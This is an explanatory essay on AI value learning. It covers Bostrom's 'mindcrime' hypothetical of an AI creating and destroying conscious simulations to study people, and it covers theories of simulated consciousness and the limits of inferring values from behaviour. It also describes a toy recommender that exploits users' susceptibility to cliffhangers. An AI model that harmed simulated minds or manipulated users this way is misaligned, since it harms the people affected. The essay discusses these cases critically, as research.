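Nick Bostrom named this problem "mind crime", now often written mindcrime, in *Is the default outcome doom?*, a chapter of his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Mindcrime is moral harm that an AI does inside its own computations, regardless of its effects on the outside world. Bostrom imagines an AI that creates trillions of conscious simulations to improve its understanding of human psychology, exposes them to various stimuli, and destroys them when it can learn nothing more from them, as scientists do with lab rats. He thinks creating sentient simulations is not always wrong, and that much depends on the lives they have, especially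 how those lives feel to them.

An idealised advisor is more likely than most AI systems to commit mindcrime, because its job is to understand people. An AI that designs bridges could perhaps avoid modelling anyone in detail.

### When a simulated mind would be conscious

In *Reality+*, Chalmers considers an intelligence agency that simulates human brains in full and subjects them to simulated torture to see how people react. He argues that a perfect simulation of a brain would have the same sort of consciousness as the original, and that moral status comes from consciousness. On this view, the agency's experiment would be horrific, and it would be wrong to kill five simulated people to save one ordinary human.

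Chalmers also has an argument against trying to make the simulations harmless by removing their capacity to suffer. He imagines "Vulcans", conscious creatures who think and perceive but never feel pleasure or pain, and says it would be monstrous to kill one to save an hour on the way to work. Removing that capacity would also make the simulations less useful to an advisor, since a Susan who could not feel lonely would be a poor guide to how the real Susan would find life on tour.

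Integrated information theory leads to a very different conclusion about ordinary computers. It measures a system's consciousness by how far its physical parts affect one another as a single whole. Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, conclude that digital computers running faithful simulations of the human brain "would experience next to nothing". According to *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), a digital computer would probably break down into many parts with no meaningful causal structure, whatever program it ran. A silicon brain with a causal structure very like a natural one, however, would be conscious as we are. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) gives an example in which a standard computer simulates a simple integrated system but has a fundamentally different causal structure. If the theory is right, the advisor could simulate Susan's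 worst lives on ordinary chips without hurting anyone, but might commit mindcrime by simulating them on chips wired like a brain.

Alexander Lerchner goes further in *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026). He argues that computation is a description of a physical process, and that only an agent who already has experiences can divide the process into meaningful symbols. If he is right, a computer could simulate consciousness without ever having it.

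Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, argue that calling something a simulation doesn't settle whether it is conscious. They are replying to the common objection that a simulated brain is no more conscious than simulated water is wet. They think the answer depends on whether the machine has states of its own that affect one another as the brain's states do, including when something disturbs them, and not on whether an observer can interpret its numbers as the voltages of neurons. If consciousness depends on that organisation, a simulation that has it is conscious, and anyone who denies that a particular simulation is conscious must say which part of the organisation it lacks. Kanai and Ma accept that a digital simulation may not be conscious if consciousness depends on chemistry or electromagnetic fields.

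Kanai and Ma also think that matching a person's behaviour is not enough. In earlier work, they counted two internal states as the same if both would produce the same outputs for every possible sequence of future inputs. By that standard, a lookup table listing Fred's response to every possible conversation is equivalent to Fred. They now say the standard probably leaves out something important for consciousness, namely the internal mechanisms that produce the responses.

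A lookup table of Fred's responses in every possible conversation would give an advisor complete knowledge of his behaviour without itself being a person, but the AI might have to simulate Fred to build it. If the advisor can make either of two remarks at each of 100 points in a conversation, there are 2^100, or about 1.3 × 10^30, possible conversations. Nobody could observe Fred in all of them, so the AI would have to compute his responses. If it did so by simulating him, the simulation would already have gone through the conversations recorded in the table.

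These disagreements are unlikely to end soon, and the problem is large even if the probability of consciousness is low. If a designer is 90% sure that ordinary computers cannot be conscious and lets an AI run the eight trillion models, the designer should still expect 0.1 × 8 trillion = 800 billion victims on average.

### What a coarse model can do

In the questions and answers at the end of his 2004 essay, Yudkowsky considers what would happen if people could not be modelled without being recreated. He replies that he can imagine and extrapolate other people, at least roughly, without creating new people in his imagination. He adds that perfect prediction is impossible, because quantum events would make even an exact copy of Fred diverge from him. CEV therefore aims only at the features of the outcome that an AI can predict with reasonable confidence.

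A good deal of advice needs no more than this. Dennett's eavesdropper predicted the arrival of two people and a bottle of wine without simulating anyone, and Fred's advisor needed to know only one of his beliefs and one of his desires. Centaur, the language model trained on psychology experiments, predicts many human choices although nobody built it by copying a brain. It now looks as though a mechanism very different from a simulated human can predict much of what people say and do, at least when the behaviour is familiar. In 2008 it was still reasonable to suspect that predicting human conversation accurately would require something close to a simulated human.

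The argument for full simulation is strongest for long reflection. Suppose a remark in Susan's fourth year would change her mind about touring, but only because of a quarrel in her second. The only way to find out where such a process leads may be to go through its steps. But the AI would have to reproduce only the steps that affect the conclusion, in enough detail to get it roughly right. Nobody knows how much of a mind that would require simulating, so it is too early to say that full simulation is necessary even here.

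Yudkowsky expects a ban on sentient simulations to limit accuracy about individuals more than about populations. Suppose an AI wants to know how strongly people would support some proposal after reflection, on a scale from 0 to 100. It makes coarse models of 10,000 people, each of which is typically wrong by about 20 points, and the errors are independent. The average is then typically wrong by only

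20 / √10,000 = 0.2 points.

The prediction for Susan is still wrong by about 20 points, so the AI cannot advise her on this basis, but its estimate for the population is excellent.

Now suppose that the ban also makes every model 5 points too favourable to the proposal. Averaging does nothing to this bias, and the typical error of the average becomes

√(5² + 0.2²) ≈ 5.004 points.

With 16 models, the random error would be 20 / √16 = 5 points, the same size as the bias, so almost all the effort spent on the other 9,984 models is wasted. This can happen even if the models don't all make the same mistake. If each model is still off by about 20 points, but the errors of any two models have a correlation of just 0.0625, the error of the average will not fall below about 5 points, however many models there are.

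Yudkowsky worried that a ban might create systematic biases, prevent the extrapolation from getting started, or block it on particular moral questions, such as which simulations count as sentient. The bias would probably be worse on some subjects than on others. If whatever makes people conscious also shapes their judgements about pain and death, models without it might be accurate about taxes but all err in the same direction about euthanasia.

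An AI could ask people for their present opinions, measure such a bias in its predictions and subtract it, but it could not do this for their extrapolated opinions. The type of error also matters. *Are LLM Agents Behaviorally Coherent?* (2025) cites findings that populations simulated with language models match average human opinion but vary far less than real people do, and flatten the differences within identity groups. If an AI's models of people were all close to the average, it might never discover the strong minority preferences that CEV is supposed to count.

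### Tests for what is not a person

Yudkowsky proposes a safeguard called a nonperson predicate, a test that certifies some computations as definitely not people and leaves the rest undecided. It returns 1 for every person and may return either 0 or 1 for anything else, so a computation that receives a 0 is safe to run. The AI would run only models of people that received a 0.

The test is allowed to err in only one direction, because one mistake is much worse than the other. If it returns 1 for a harmless model, the AI loses a useful tool, but if it returns 0 for a person, the AI may torture or kill someone. *The Interests of Digital Minds* illustrates this with two pest exterminators who have sealed a building and hear what may be knocking inside. One is not certain that it is more than the wind, and the other wrongly concludes that they should start fumigating.

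A test that is merely very accurate would not be good enough. Suppose an AI considers a trillion models, of which 1%, or 10 billion, would be people. A test that wrongly clears 1% of the people lets the AI run 100 million of them. Yudkowsky suggests having several predicates and accepting a 0 from any one of them, which would clear more of the harmless models. But this also adds up the predicates' mistakes. If each of ten predicates wrongly clears 1% of people, independently of the others, together they clear

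1 − 0.99^10 ≈ 9.6%.

A predicate that always returns 1 is easy to write and perfectly safe, but it is useless because it never clears anything as a nonperson. Yudkowsky admitted that he had no nontrivial predicate to offer.

Theories of consciousness do suggest some predicates. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) explains that integrated information theory gives a score of zero to any purely feed-forward system, one in which signals never loop back, and that a feed-forward system can carry out any input-output function. A predicate that cleared every feed-forward model would therefore be very generous, because some such model could reproduce any behaviour the AI might study. But it would be safe only if the theory is true. A more cautious designer would clear only those models that every serious theory regards as unconscious, and these might not predict much about Susan.

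A commenter on Yudkowsky's post pointed out that the AI could still reason abstractly about the hypotheses it is forbidden to run, as a mathematician can prove things about a program without running it. Yudkowsky agreed that this was an important distinction. The commenter also recognised that this reasoning is itself a computation, so the predicate would have to clear it too. The predicate is also a computation, and if it tests a program by running it and asking it whether it is conscious, it has already created any person it finds.

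Another reader asked why the programmers had to solve this problem when they could leave it to the AI, like other hard moral questions. Yudkowsky answered that the AI would have to understand consciousness "without ever simulating anything conscious". CEV would normally settle a question about personhood by extrapolating people's views on it. But to do that, the AI would have to model people thinking hard about their own experience, and those models seem especially likely to be people. The AI would therefore need to know which models are people before it could safely run the extrapolation.

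An AI might partly escape this circularity by learning from what people have already written which computations they think might be people, before it could model any of those writers in detail. It would only have to leave every doubtful case undecided, which doesn't require understanding consciousness. But Chalmers, Tononi and Lerchner disagree about so many cases that an AI deferring to all their doubts might clear hardly any useful models as not being people. Programs unlike any that people have discussed would be even harder to judge.

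### Blurred models, volunteers and survivors

An AI could make its models more abstract by replacing definite details with probabilities, so that it never represents one particular Susan. Yudkowsky replies that an element marked "abstract" is still part of the computation and still interacts with the other elements, and that nobody knows whether abstraction prevents the whole from being conscious. He is right that the label guarantees nothing, but the degree and kind of abstraction surely matter. A table giving the chance that someone like Susan will quit in each year of touring has almost none of the internal organisation that Kanai and Ma describe. A model might have a lot of it if it leaves some of Susan's details uncertain but still simulates her remembering, worrying and reasoning from day to day.

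The advisor could also ask for volunteers. The real Susan could consent to being simulated, but she would not be the one living in the hotel rooms. Her simulation would start out equally willing, which counts for something morally. If it changed its mind after a month, however, the advisor would have to stop and would never learn about the later years. Volunteers would probably also differ from everyone else in their attitudes to risk, privacy and death, so an AI that simulated only volunteers would have a shared bias of its own. Consent to the simulation also leaves other questions open. *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025) raises the issue of whether people may confine AI systems to environments of their choosing or keep them under surveillance, if those systems matter morally for their own sake.

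The AI could also keep its simulated people running instead of deleting them. If it simulated a thousand versions of everyone alive, it would have to keep eight trillion people running. Storing them would take less computation, and may be less bad than deleting them. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), Scott Aaronson allows that the moral status of brain emulations could differ from that of organic humans for practical reasons, and the possibility of restoring an emulation from a backup might be one. But a backup doesn't prevent suffering while the simulation runs. An advisor that avoided suffering by simulating only the pleasant versions of Susan's life would learn nothing about the others, and might well recommend a tour that would make her miserable.

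Abstract models look like the best of these options because they may avoid creating anyone. The others would improve how an AI treats people it has already created.

### Language models that imitate people

Researchers already use language models to play human subjects. *From ChatGPT to DeepSeek* (2025) says such simulations "sidestep many ethical issues" raised by studies like the Stanford Prison Experiment, which distressed its participants. That is true only if the simulation contains nobody who could be distressed, which is probably the case for present systems. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) judges that current AI systems matter morally for their own sake only if most mainstream theories of morality or cognition are wrong, or if the systems meet those theories' requirements in some non-obvious way.

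It is less clear what to look for in such a system. A model that imitates Susan produces a character, and the character might have a mind even if the model does not, or the reverse. The philosopher Jonathan Birch calls the characters in chatbots an illusion, since one reply may come from a data centre in Vancouver and the next from one in Virginia, with only the text of the conversation to connect them. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, answer that the character emerges in the exchange between the user and the model, rather than inside any one model. On a view they take from Dennett, the character really has beliefs and desires if ascribing them to it is the most efficient way to predict the conversation. They take no position on whether it is conscious.

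Keeling and Street think a convincing character can lack a mind. They describe two friends, Roberta and Callum, who play a ruthless queen and a rambling bard in Dungeons and Dragons. Ascribing minds to the queen and the bard helps to predict the game, but an explanation that mentions only the players' minds is simpler and more robust. By this test, a Susan imagined by an AI has no mind of her own so long as the AI's beliefs and aims explain everything she does. That fits Yudkowsky's remark that he can imagine people without creating them. The test gives less reason to think that a model has no mind if it is detailed enough to surprise the AI running it.

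If a language model were conscious, it might not have the feelings its character described. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) reports an argument by Simon that the experience of a conscious transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, would belong to its computation and not automatically to the character in its output. On this view, a model might feel no grief while writing a heartbroken Susan, or suffer while writing a cheerful one, so a researcher could not tell from the transcripts which simulations to stop.

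It is also unclear how many subjects there would be. *One reason why we might be especially uncertain about AI* distinguishes views on which the being whose welfare matters is the base model, each conversation, or each processing event within a conversation. If an advisor asks a million simulated Susans ten questions each, and each answer counts as one event, it has dealt with one, a million or ten million subjects on these views respectively. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, favours treating the conversation as the subject, though he ascribes only "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires" to what we talk to. Shanahan adds the complication that a model may play a whole distribution of characters at the same time.

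Most of this debate assumes that the simulated Susan matters morally only if she is conscious. *Artificial Persons* (2026) argues that the focus on sentience has obscured a more direct way AI systems could have a robust moral status. If so, a nonperson predicate based on a theory of consciousness could correctly identify which computations are conscious and still classify as nonpersons some that it would be wrong to create and delete at will.

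## Why a perfect prediction of behaviour does not reveal values

Suppose an advisor can fully simulate Susan without wronging anyone, and can therefore predict what she would say or do in any situation. It still has to infer her values from those predictions. Computer scientists have studied a simpler version of this task since at least 2000, and their results suggest that no amount of information about behaviour is enough by itself to identify a person's values.

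### Inferring a reward function

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, which scores each outcome by how much an agent values it, and searches for behaviour that earns a high total score. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the behaviour and searches for a reward function that would explain it. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, quotes an early paper in which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out that a reward function often describes behaviour much more concisely than a list of actions. For example, a driver's thousands of small steering movements may all follow from wanting to arrive soon without hitting anything. An AI that has learned this goal can drive on roads the driver never took, and perhaps do so better than the driver.

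To infer rewards from behaviour, the AI must assume how the two are related. The simplest assumption is that people always do what is best according to their own reward function. A common alternative is that they choose better options more often than worse ones.

Even when the assumption is correct, behaviour does not fully determine the reward function. Doubling every reward, for example, does not change what the driver should do, though this ambiguity is harmless. A theorem in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) covers a less obvious ambiguity. Suppose a driver gains five points on entering a car park and loses them again on leaving, with a small adjustment for how much the driver discounts the future. The best route is the same with or without these points, so we cannot tell whether they exist from any record of the driver's behaviour, however long.

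An AI can also mistake a means for an end. In an example from *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025), Miriam gets a flu vaccination, and an AI infers that she finds being vaccinated rewarding in itself, when she only wants to avoid the flu. If a pill later gave better protection, this AI would still book her an injection. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a case in which even a slight confusion of this kind causes severe misalignment.

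### Planners and reward functions

Unlike Miriam and the driver, many people go wrong in systematic ways when they try to get what they want. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) therefore separates a person's reward function, R, from their planner, p, which is the process, rational or not, that turns R into behaviour. Behaviour here means a complete list of what the person would do in every situation, and it results from applying p to R.

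Armstrong and Mindermann give the AI this complete list from the start, so it has nothing left to learn by watching. It has to find the planner p and the reward function R behind the behaviour. But for any reward function, some planner turns it into exactly the observed behaviour, so the behaviour doesn't rule out any reward function.

Consider Fred, who asks for box A, finds it empty and swears. The obvious reading is that he wanted the diamond and made a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three "degenerate" readings that fit just as well:

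- Fred is perfectly rational, and his reward function gives 1 to whatever he actually does and 0 to everything else. He wanted to ask for box A, and then he wanted to swear.
- Fred is perfectly anti-rational, and always picks the action he values least. His reward function gives −1 to whatever he does and 0 to everything else, so he wanted anything but this.
- Fred has no values at all. His reward function is 0 everywhere, and his planner produces the same behaviour whatever reward function it receives.

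Fred's behaviour also fits the opposite of the obvious reading, in which he dreads diamonds but consistently fails to avoid them. If we reverse every value in his true reward function and pair it with a planner that reverses the values again before acting, his behaviour stays the same.

### Tea and coffee

A small calculation shows how the ambiguity arises. Someone who can have tea or coffee takes tea 90% of the time. A standard model gives the chance of tea as

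1 / (1 + exp(−b·d)),

where d is how much more the person values tea than coffee, and b is how rational they are. When b is large they nearly always take the drink they value more, when b is 0 they choose at random, and when b is negative they tend to take the one they value less. Setting the chance to 0.9 gives exp(−b·d) = 1/9, so b·d = ln 9, or about 2.2. If b is 1, then d is 2.2. If b is 2, d is 1.1, and if b is −1, d is −2.2.

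Observing more choices does not separate b from d. Suppose the person also takes tea over water 75% of the time, which makes b·d equal to ln 3, or about 1.1, for this pair. The AI can now infer that the gap between tea and coffee is twice the gap between tea and water. But if b is 1, the person likes tea most and coffee least, and if b is −1, the order is reversed. In both cases, the person would take water over coffee 75% of the time, so testing that choice would not help either.

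*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) adds a term for defaults, such as a habit or the order in which someone presents the options. The chance of tea then depends on the default plus b·d, where b now measures how much attention the person pays to the difference. If the tea is at the front of the cupboard, the default might account for the whole 2.2, and the person might not care which they drink.

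| How the person chooses | b | Default towards tea | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usually takes the drink they value more | 1 | 0 | 2.2 |
| Does so more reliably, but cares less | 2 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Usually takes the drink they value less | −1 | 0 | −2.2 |
| Takes whatever is at the front | 1 | 2.2 | 0 |

The difference between the top two rows matters little to an advisor with one client, since tea is better in both, but it matters when the advisor has to weigh this person's preference for tea against somebody else's preference for coffee. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) finds the same ambiguity in competitive games, where a careful player with little at stake behaves like a careless player with a lot at stake.

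A wrong sign is much worse, because the advisor would then serve the wrong drink every time. Observing more people may not correct it. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) considers a case in which several experts compare options and an AI doesn't know which of them to trust. Reversing both the reward function and which experts count as trustworthy leaves every predicted comparison unchanged.

An AI that takes all these possibilities seriously can't do well by being careful. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever the AI does, under some reward function it falls short of the best result by at least half the largest possible shortfall. If d could be 2.2 or −2.2, serving either drink risks a loss of 2.2. Choosing by coin toss loses an average of 1.1, exactly half as much, whichever value is correct.

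### Why the simplest explanation is not the right one

Scientists often face several theories that fit all the data, and they usually prefer the simplest. They reject, for example, the theory that angels push the planets exactly as general relativity predicts. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this preference does not eliminate the degenerate readings of Fred, even though those readings look similarly contrived.

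The complexity of a planner and reward function is the length of the shortest computer program that produces them. Any pair that fits Fred's behaviour can generate that behaviour by applying the planner to the reward function, so no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. Each degenerate pair consists of the behaviour and a short instruction, such as "give a reward of 1 to whatever Fred does", so it is only slightly more complex than the behaviour and is among the simplest pairs available.

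The correct pair is probably longer, because it has to record which parts of Fred's behaviour are mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. Besides identifying this as a bias, the correct pair has to specify how much of each person's offer came from it, and why the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. American and Indian participants explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and some participants in another study changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument. So the correct pair also has to specify whose standards of rationality it uses, and Fred's behaviour does not contain that information.

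Suppose a program for Fred's behaviour takes a million bits, a degenerate pair adds 300, and a correct account of his mistakes adds 10,000. A standard simplicity rule halves a theory's initial probability for each extra bit, so the correct pair starts out 2^9,700 times less probable than the degenerate one. Observing Fred's behaviour never reduces this ratio, because both pairs predict everything he does.

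Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the correct pair is longer, and they support this with qualitative arguments. No conjecture is needed to compare the correct pair with its mirror image, which is longer by only two minus signs. Simplicity therefore gives almost no reason to conclude that Fred likes diamonds rather than dreads them.

Program length depends on the programming language, so somebody could design a language in which the correct pair is a single character, but they would already have to know the correct pair. Some degenerate pairs run slowly because they recompute Fred's behaviour for every action they score, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that counting running time as well as length does not remove the problem. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but it would let in others that use different kinds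 of trick in different situations.

*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* contrasts preferences with physics. A physicist who believed in the angels would make the same predictions as everyone else, and the error would do no harm. But an advisor uses its theory of Fred to decide what to give him, so two theories that predict the same behaviour can lead it to opposite actions.

### What a full simulation adds

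A full simulation settles some questions that a record of past behaviour leaves open. The advisor could put the coffee at the front of the simulated cupboard and see whether the person still reaches for the tea. It could tell a simulated Miriam about the pill, or find out how Fred would react to a diamond. Much of our uncertainty about people comes from never having seen them in the most revealing situation, and a simulation could create any situation.

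A perfect prediction only completes the list of behaviour that Armstrong and Mindermann gave their AI at the start. If the person still takes tea from the back of the cupboard, they may like tea, or they may like coffee and consistently act against their own preferences. Asking the simulated person doesn't settle which is true, because the answer is more behaviour, and someone who always fails to get what they want would presumably also fail to say what they want.

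In what Christiano calls "the easy goal inference problem", an AI has unlimited computing power and a table of everything a person would do after any sequence of observations, and has to find a reasonable approximation to what the person wants. He considers even this version far from solved. He says that methods that treat people's mistakes as simple random errors can work in narrow domains where people are nearly rational, like driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city or running a company.

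Christiano's argument applies to ordinary people as well as to strange cases like the anti-rational Fred. Machine learning normally improves a model by making it more accurate, but a perfectly accurate model still reproduces the person's mistakes, as in the example of the glass of bleach. Accuracy does not show which parts of their behaviour to discard. The model of human error is therefore "the main affair". Christiano doubts that describing how people depart from rationality is any easier than describing everything they do. He also suspects that cognitive scientists will eventually reject the question as badly defined.

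*The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) describes a toy model of a service that recommends a video each day. Whether users watched to the end depended on how well the video suited their preferences and how well its tricks, such as cliffhangers, worked on them. A system with full information about both, which could therefore predict viewing as well as possible, chose the video the user was most likely to finish. Users finished about 77% of its videos but were worse off than if they had done something else, scoring about −2.4 on average. When a system instead chose the video users would most enjoy, they finished only about 46% of the videos but scored about +3. An observer who took viewing as a measure of value would have wrongly ranked the first system higher.

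Christiano's 2012 scheme partly avoids inferring values from behaviour by accepting whatever the simulated brain concludes. But this requires an assumption about the planner, namely that the person makes no serious mistakes when finally writing down what they value. This is plausible, but more simulation would not test it.

### Whether knowing the mechanism helps

A full simulation of Susan also contains the workings of her mind. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that knowing these could help, and give an example from poker. Alice has a full house and will lose only if Bob holds the last two tens. Bob has been betting very confidently, and Alice calls. She may want Bob's money, or she may be attracted to him and want to flatter him by losing. Her reasoning could show which. If she estimated her chances from the cards and called because she expected to win, she wants the money. If she called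 because she judged from Bob's confidence that she would lose, she is attracted to him and wants to flatter him.

The example assumes that we know what the parts of her reasoning refer to. In a computer program, a variable called "chance of winning" might not represent the chance of winning, and the parts of a brain have no labels. In *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong argues that simplicity is a good guide for inferring mechanism from behaviour but a poor one for inferring attitudes from mechanism, because the simplest way to label the parts calls almost everything "action selection" and leaves no role for preferences, as with the Fred who has no values.

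*Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* describes a simple agent whose complete algorithm fits in one sentence. The agent presses one button until an outsider presses a switch, then presses another button until the outsider presses the switch again. It may want to obey the switch, or it may want only to press its original button and the switch interferes by overriding that preference. Both interpretations are consistent with the algorithm, so knowing the algorithm is not enough to determine what the agent wants.

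A commenter on *Learning human preferences* is more optimistic. When two hockey teams change ends, each starts attacking the goal it was defending. A description that separates a team's aims from how it plays then needs only one small change, whereas a description without aims has to be rewritten from scratch. If separating aims from methods makes a description shorter, an AI looking for short descriptions may well find people's preferences. This is a good reason to expect a compact model of Susan to contain parts resembling preferences. The degenerate pairs remain possible, since one can call the whole compact model a planner, but the correct division might then be easy to see. Armstrong agrees that this could be true and thinks researchers should investigate it empirically.

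Some researchers have proposed which parts of the brain to look at:

- *Human preferences as RL critic values* identifies preferences with the outputs of the brain's "critic", a system that estimates how good a situation is. When people act from habit, the critic may play no part until the action is over.
- Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, whose work the Center for Human-Compatible AI summarises in CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), hold that values are many separate influences on decisions. Past rewards formed each of them, and each becomes active in particular contexts. Seeing a friend smile, for example, strengthens whatever thoughts led to seeing the friend.
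- De Font-Reaulx distinguishes basic reward, roughly how positive or negative an experience is, from the value a person computes for an outcome by predicting its effects. An AI that knew how these are connected could infer that someone doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom without ever seeing them near a scorpion.

Knowledge of this kind would probably rule out the most extreme mistakes. If a signal in the brain strengthens whatever behaviour precedes it, "punishment" is clearly the wrong word for that signal. An advisor that knew the mechanism could therefore conclude that Fred does not dread diamonds by making only a weak assumption that nearly everyone shares.

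Knowing the mechanism helps less with ordinary conflicts within a person. When someone smokes every day and wishes they did not, their brain's reward signal may favour the cigarette while their calm judgement favours quitting. A perfect map of the brain would show both, and how strong each is in every situation. In *AI Alignment and Human Reward*, Butlin notes that humans value things in many different ways, and asks which of these an AI should aim at. Neuroscientists can describe each way of valuing, but their descriptions do not determine which one that should be.

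### Building human error into the model

If neither behaviour nor mechanism settles which values a person has, the remaining option is to assume something about how people make mistakes. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) does this for false beliefs and for temptation. To model temptation, it divides the value of an outcome d days away by 1 + k·d, where k measures impatience. With k = 1, $100 today is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 55, so the person takes the $100. But $100 in 30 days is worth about 3.23 (100/31), and $110 in 31 days is worth about 3.44 (110/32). The person therefore plans to wait for the $110, but takes the $100 when day 30 arrives.

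Evans and colleagues simulate characters who walk around a small grid looking for lunch. One heads for a vegetarian café but goes into a doughnut shop on the way. Another takes a longer route to the café that avoids the shop. An AI that allows only for random error has trouble explaining either path. Their model considers preferences, beliefs and impatience together, and can infer that the first walker gave in to temptation and the second expected to be tempted. It also allows for other explanations, such as the second walker heading for a noodle shop without knowing it was closed.

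In a further test, a character chose doughnuts in two episodes out of three. The model assigned a 59% probability to the character preferring the vegetarian café, whereas a model that did not account for temptation inferred a preference for doughnuts. Of 50 human judges, 54% also thought the character preferred the café. This is weak support, because an even split is within the margin of error of 7 percentage points. Better evidence comes from 120 participants who knew the character's earlier choices and rated possible reasons for each path. They gave the highest ratings to giving in to temptation or avoiding it.

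The model avoids Armstrong and Mindermann's result by excluding most planners. Its b can't be negative, and its characters can be ignorant, impatient or careless but not perverse. These restrictions are sensible, but they don't come from the data. If people err in a way that the model omits, the model will count the error as a preference. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) applies a similar approach to language models' choices and allows for more kinds of error, including repetition, short-sighted planning and occasional lapses.

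Listing every human bias by hand looks hopeless, so some researchers have tried to learn the biases as well. On the podcast AXRP (2020), Rohin Shah describes an attempt that used deep learning. Shah also introduced a post by Armstrong on whether an AI could learn biases and rewards together, and gave the answer as "Not without more assumptions". Armstrong and Mindermann mention a promising method that adds an assumption the data can't supply, by starting with a nearly rational model of the planner and then adapting it to a person's behaviour.

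### Using people's own judgements of error

People constantly judge one another's mistakes, and often agree. Since behaviour alone cannot support these judgements, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share assumptions about rationality that they did not learn from observation. The two researchers call these "normative assumptions" and hope that a small set of them would let an AI infer the rest.

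Armstrong's main candidate for a normative assumption is that expressions of regret are accurate. In *Normative assumptions regret*, someone receives either a sword or an iPhone. They say they are happy if it is the sword and unhappy if it is the iPhone. Without further assumptions, what they say is compatible with preferring either one. If we assume that their expressions of regret are accurate, we can conclude that they prefer the sword.

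It is still possible, though odd, that the person wants the sword, intends to lie about it and fails. But observing more behaviour now helps, because if the person repeatedly tries to get swords and is pleased to receive them, the simplest explanation is that they are rational and like swords. Once an assumption fixes what the person values in some cases, an AI can learn from those cases how well the person pursues those values.

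Armstrong doesn't claim that the assumption is always right. People praise presents they dislike when an elderly relative is watching, and a commenter imagines somebody who regrets every choice. Specifying when to believe regret requires much more knowledge about people. One could ask them which regrets are genuine, or look for signs of this in the brain, but each method assumes that something else is reliable. *Normative assumptions* extends the idea from regret to everything people say about themselves, and the same difficulty arises because people sometimes lie. Gorman and Armstrong compare the assumptions to labels in machine learning. An AI can't learn values from unlabelled behaviour, but it may be able to if people label some of it, for example by pointing out that a red-faced person shouting insults is angry and not enjoying it.

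Armstrong holds that normative assumptions help define a person's reward function and are not evidence about one that exists independently. A commenter replied that someone who believes in objective facts about value could use the same method and regard the assumptions as true. An engineer may not have to settle this disagreement, but it affects what counts as a mistake. An AI that infers Fred's values correctly from his regret can't be wrong about them if regret defines what he values, but it can be if regret is only evidence. *The Specification Trap* (2025) adds that assuming people have a utility function, as most of these methods do, is itself a normative commitment. No planner and reward function would fit someone well if their values conflict and can't be ranked on a single scale.

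### What recent results require

Several results from 2025 and 2026 show exactly what an AI must assume to recover values from behaviour. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that many reward functions can explain the same choices. To narrow them down, an AI needs restrictive assumptions about how people choose, observations from several environments, or limits on what it will use the inferred reward function for.

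An AI that makes only weak assumptions about people's rationality tends to learn very little about their values. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies people who are still learning what is best for them. If the AI assumes only that their mistakes become negligible in the long run, it can identify their favourite action in each situation but not how they rank the others. To learn that ranking, it has to assume something stronger, such as that they make small mistakes more often than large ones. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) allows every person to be imperfect, but requires someone to state in advance how far from optimal each of them might be.

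People's preferences are easier to learn when they have to decide under uncertainty, according to *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021). Suppose a doctor treats patients whenever the chance of disease is above 20%. At exactly 20%, the doctor is indifferent between a 20% risk of leaving a disease untreated and an 80% risk of treating somebody healthy, so the doctor must consider the first mistake four times as bad as the second. If every patient were obviously ill or obviously healthy, the doctor's choices would not reveal this ratio. A simulation could present as many borderline patients as the AI needed.

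Simulation has a similar advantage in *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026). Imagine somebody who repeatedly chooses among restaurants and remembers one bad meal in five as a good one. If half of a restaurant's meals are good, this person remembers 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 60% of them as good. An AI that sees only their choices cannot distinguish them from an unbiased person in a town where the meals really are good that often. Biechy and colleagues prove that no method based on choices alone can do better than guessing between the two.

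Intervening can help if the person has confirmation bias and discounts bad meals more heavily the more they trust a restaurant. If the AI arranges a series of bad meals at the person's favourite restaurant, an unbiased customer will stop going, while a strongly biased one will keep going back. The test may fail for biases that do not depend on what the person already believes. An advisor with a full simulation could run such tests on the simulated person instead of the real one. But the proof assumes that people want good meals and choose restaurants in a particular way, so it does not cover a person who wants bad meals.

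Xing shows that people's comparisons are compatible with many different reward functions when the AI does not know how much attention they paid or what they choose by default. A person may choose almost at random between two chatbot answers because the answers are equally good, or because one contains a serious error that is hard to spot. In data from a perceptual task, the time people took to choose gave information about how much the options differed, which a single choice did not. So a record of how somebody chooses can be more informative than the choice, provided the AI knows how hesitation relates to value.

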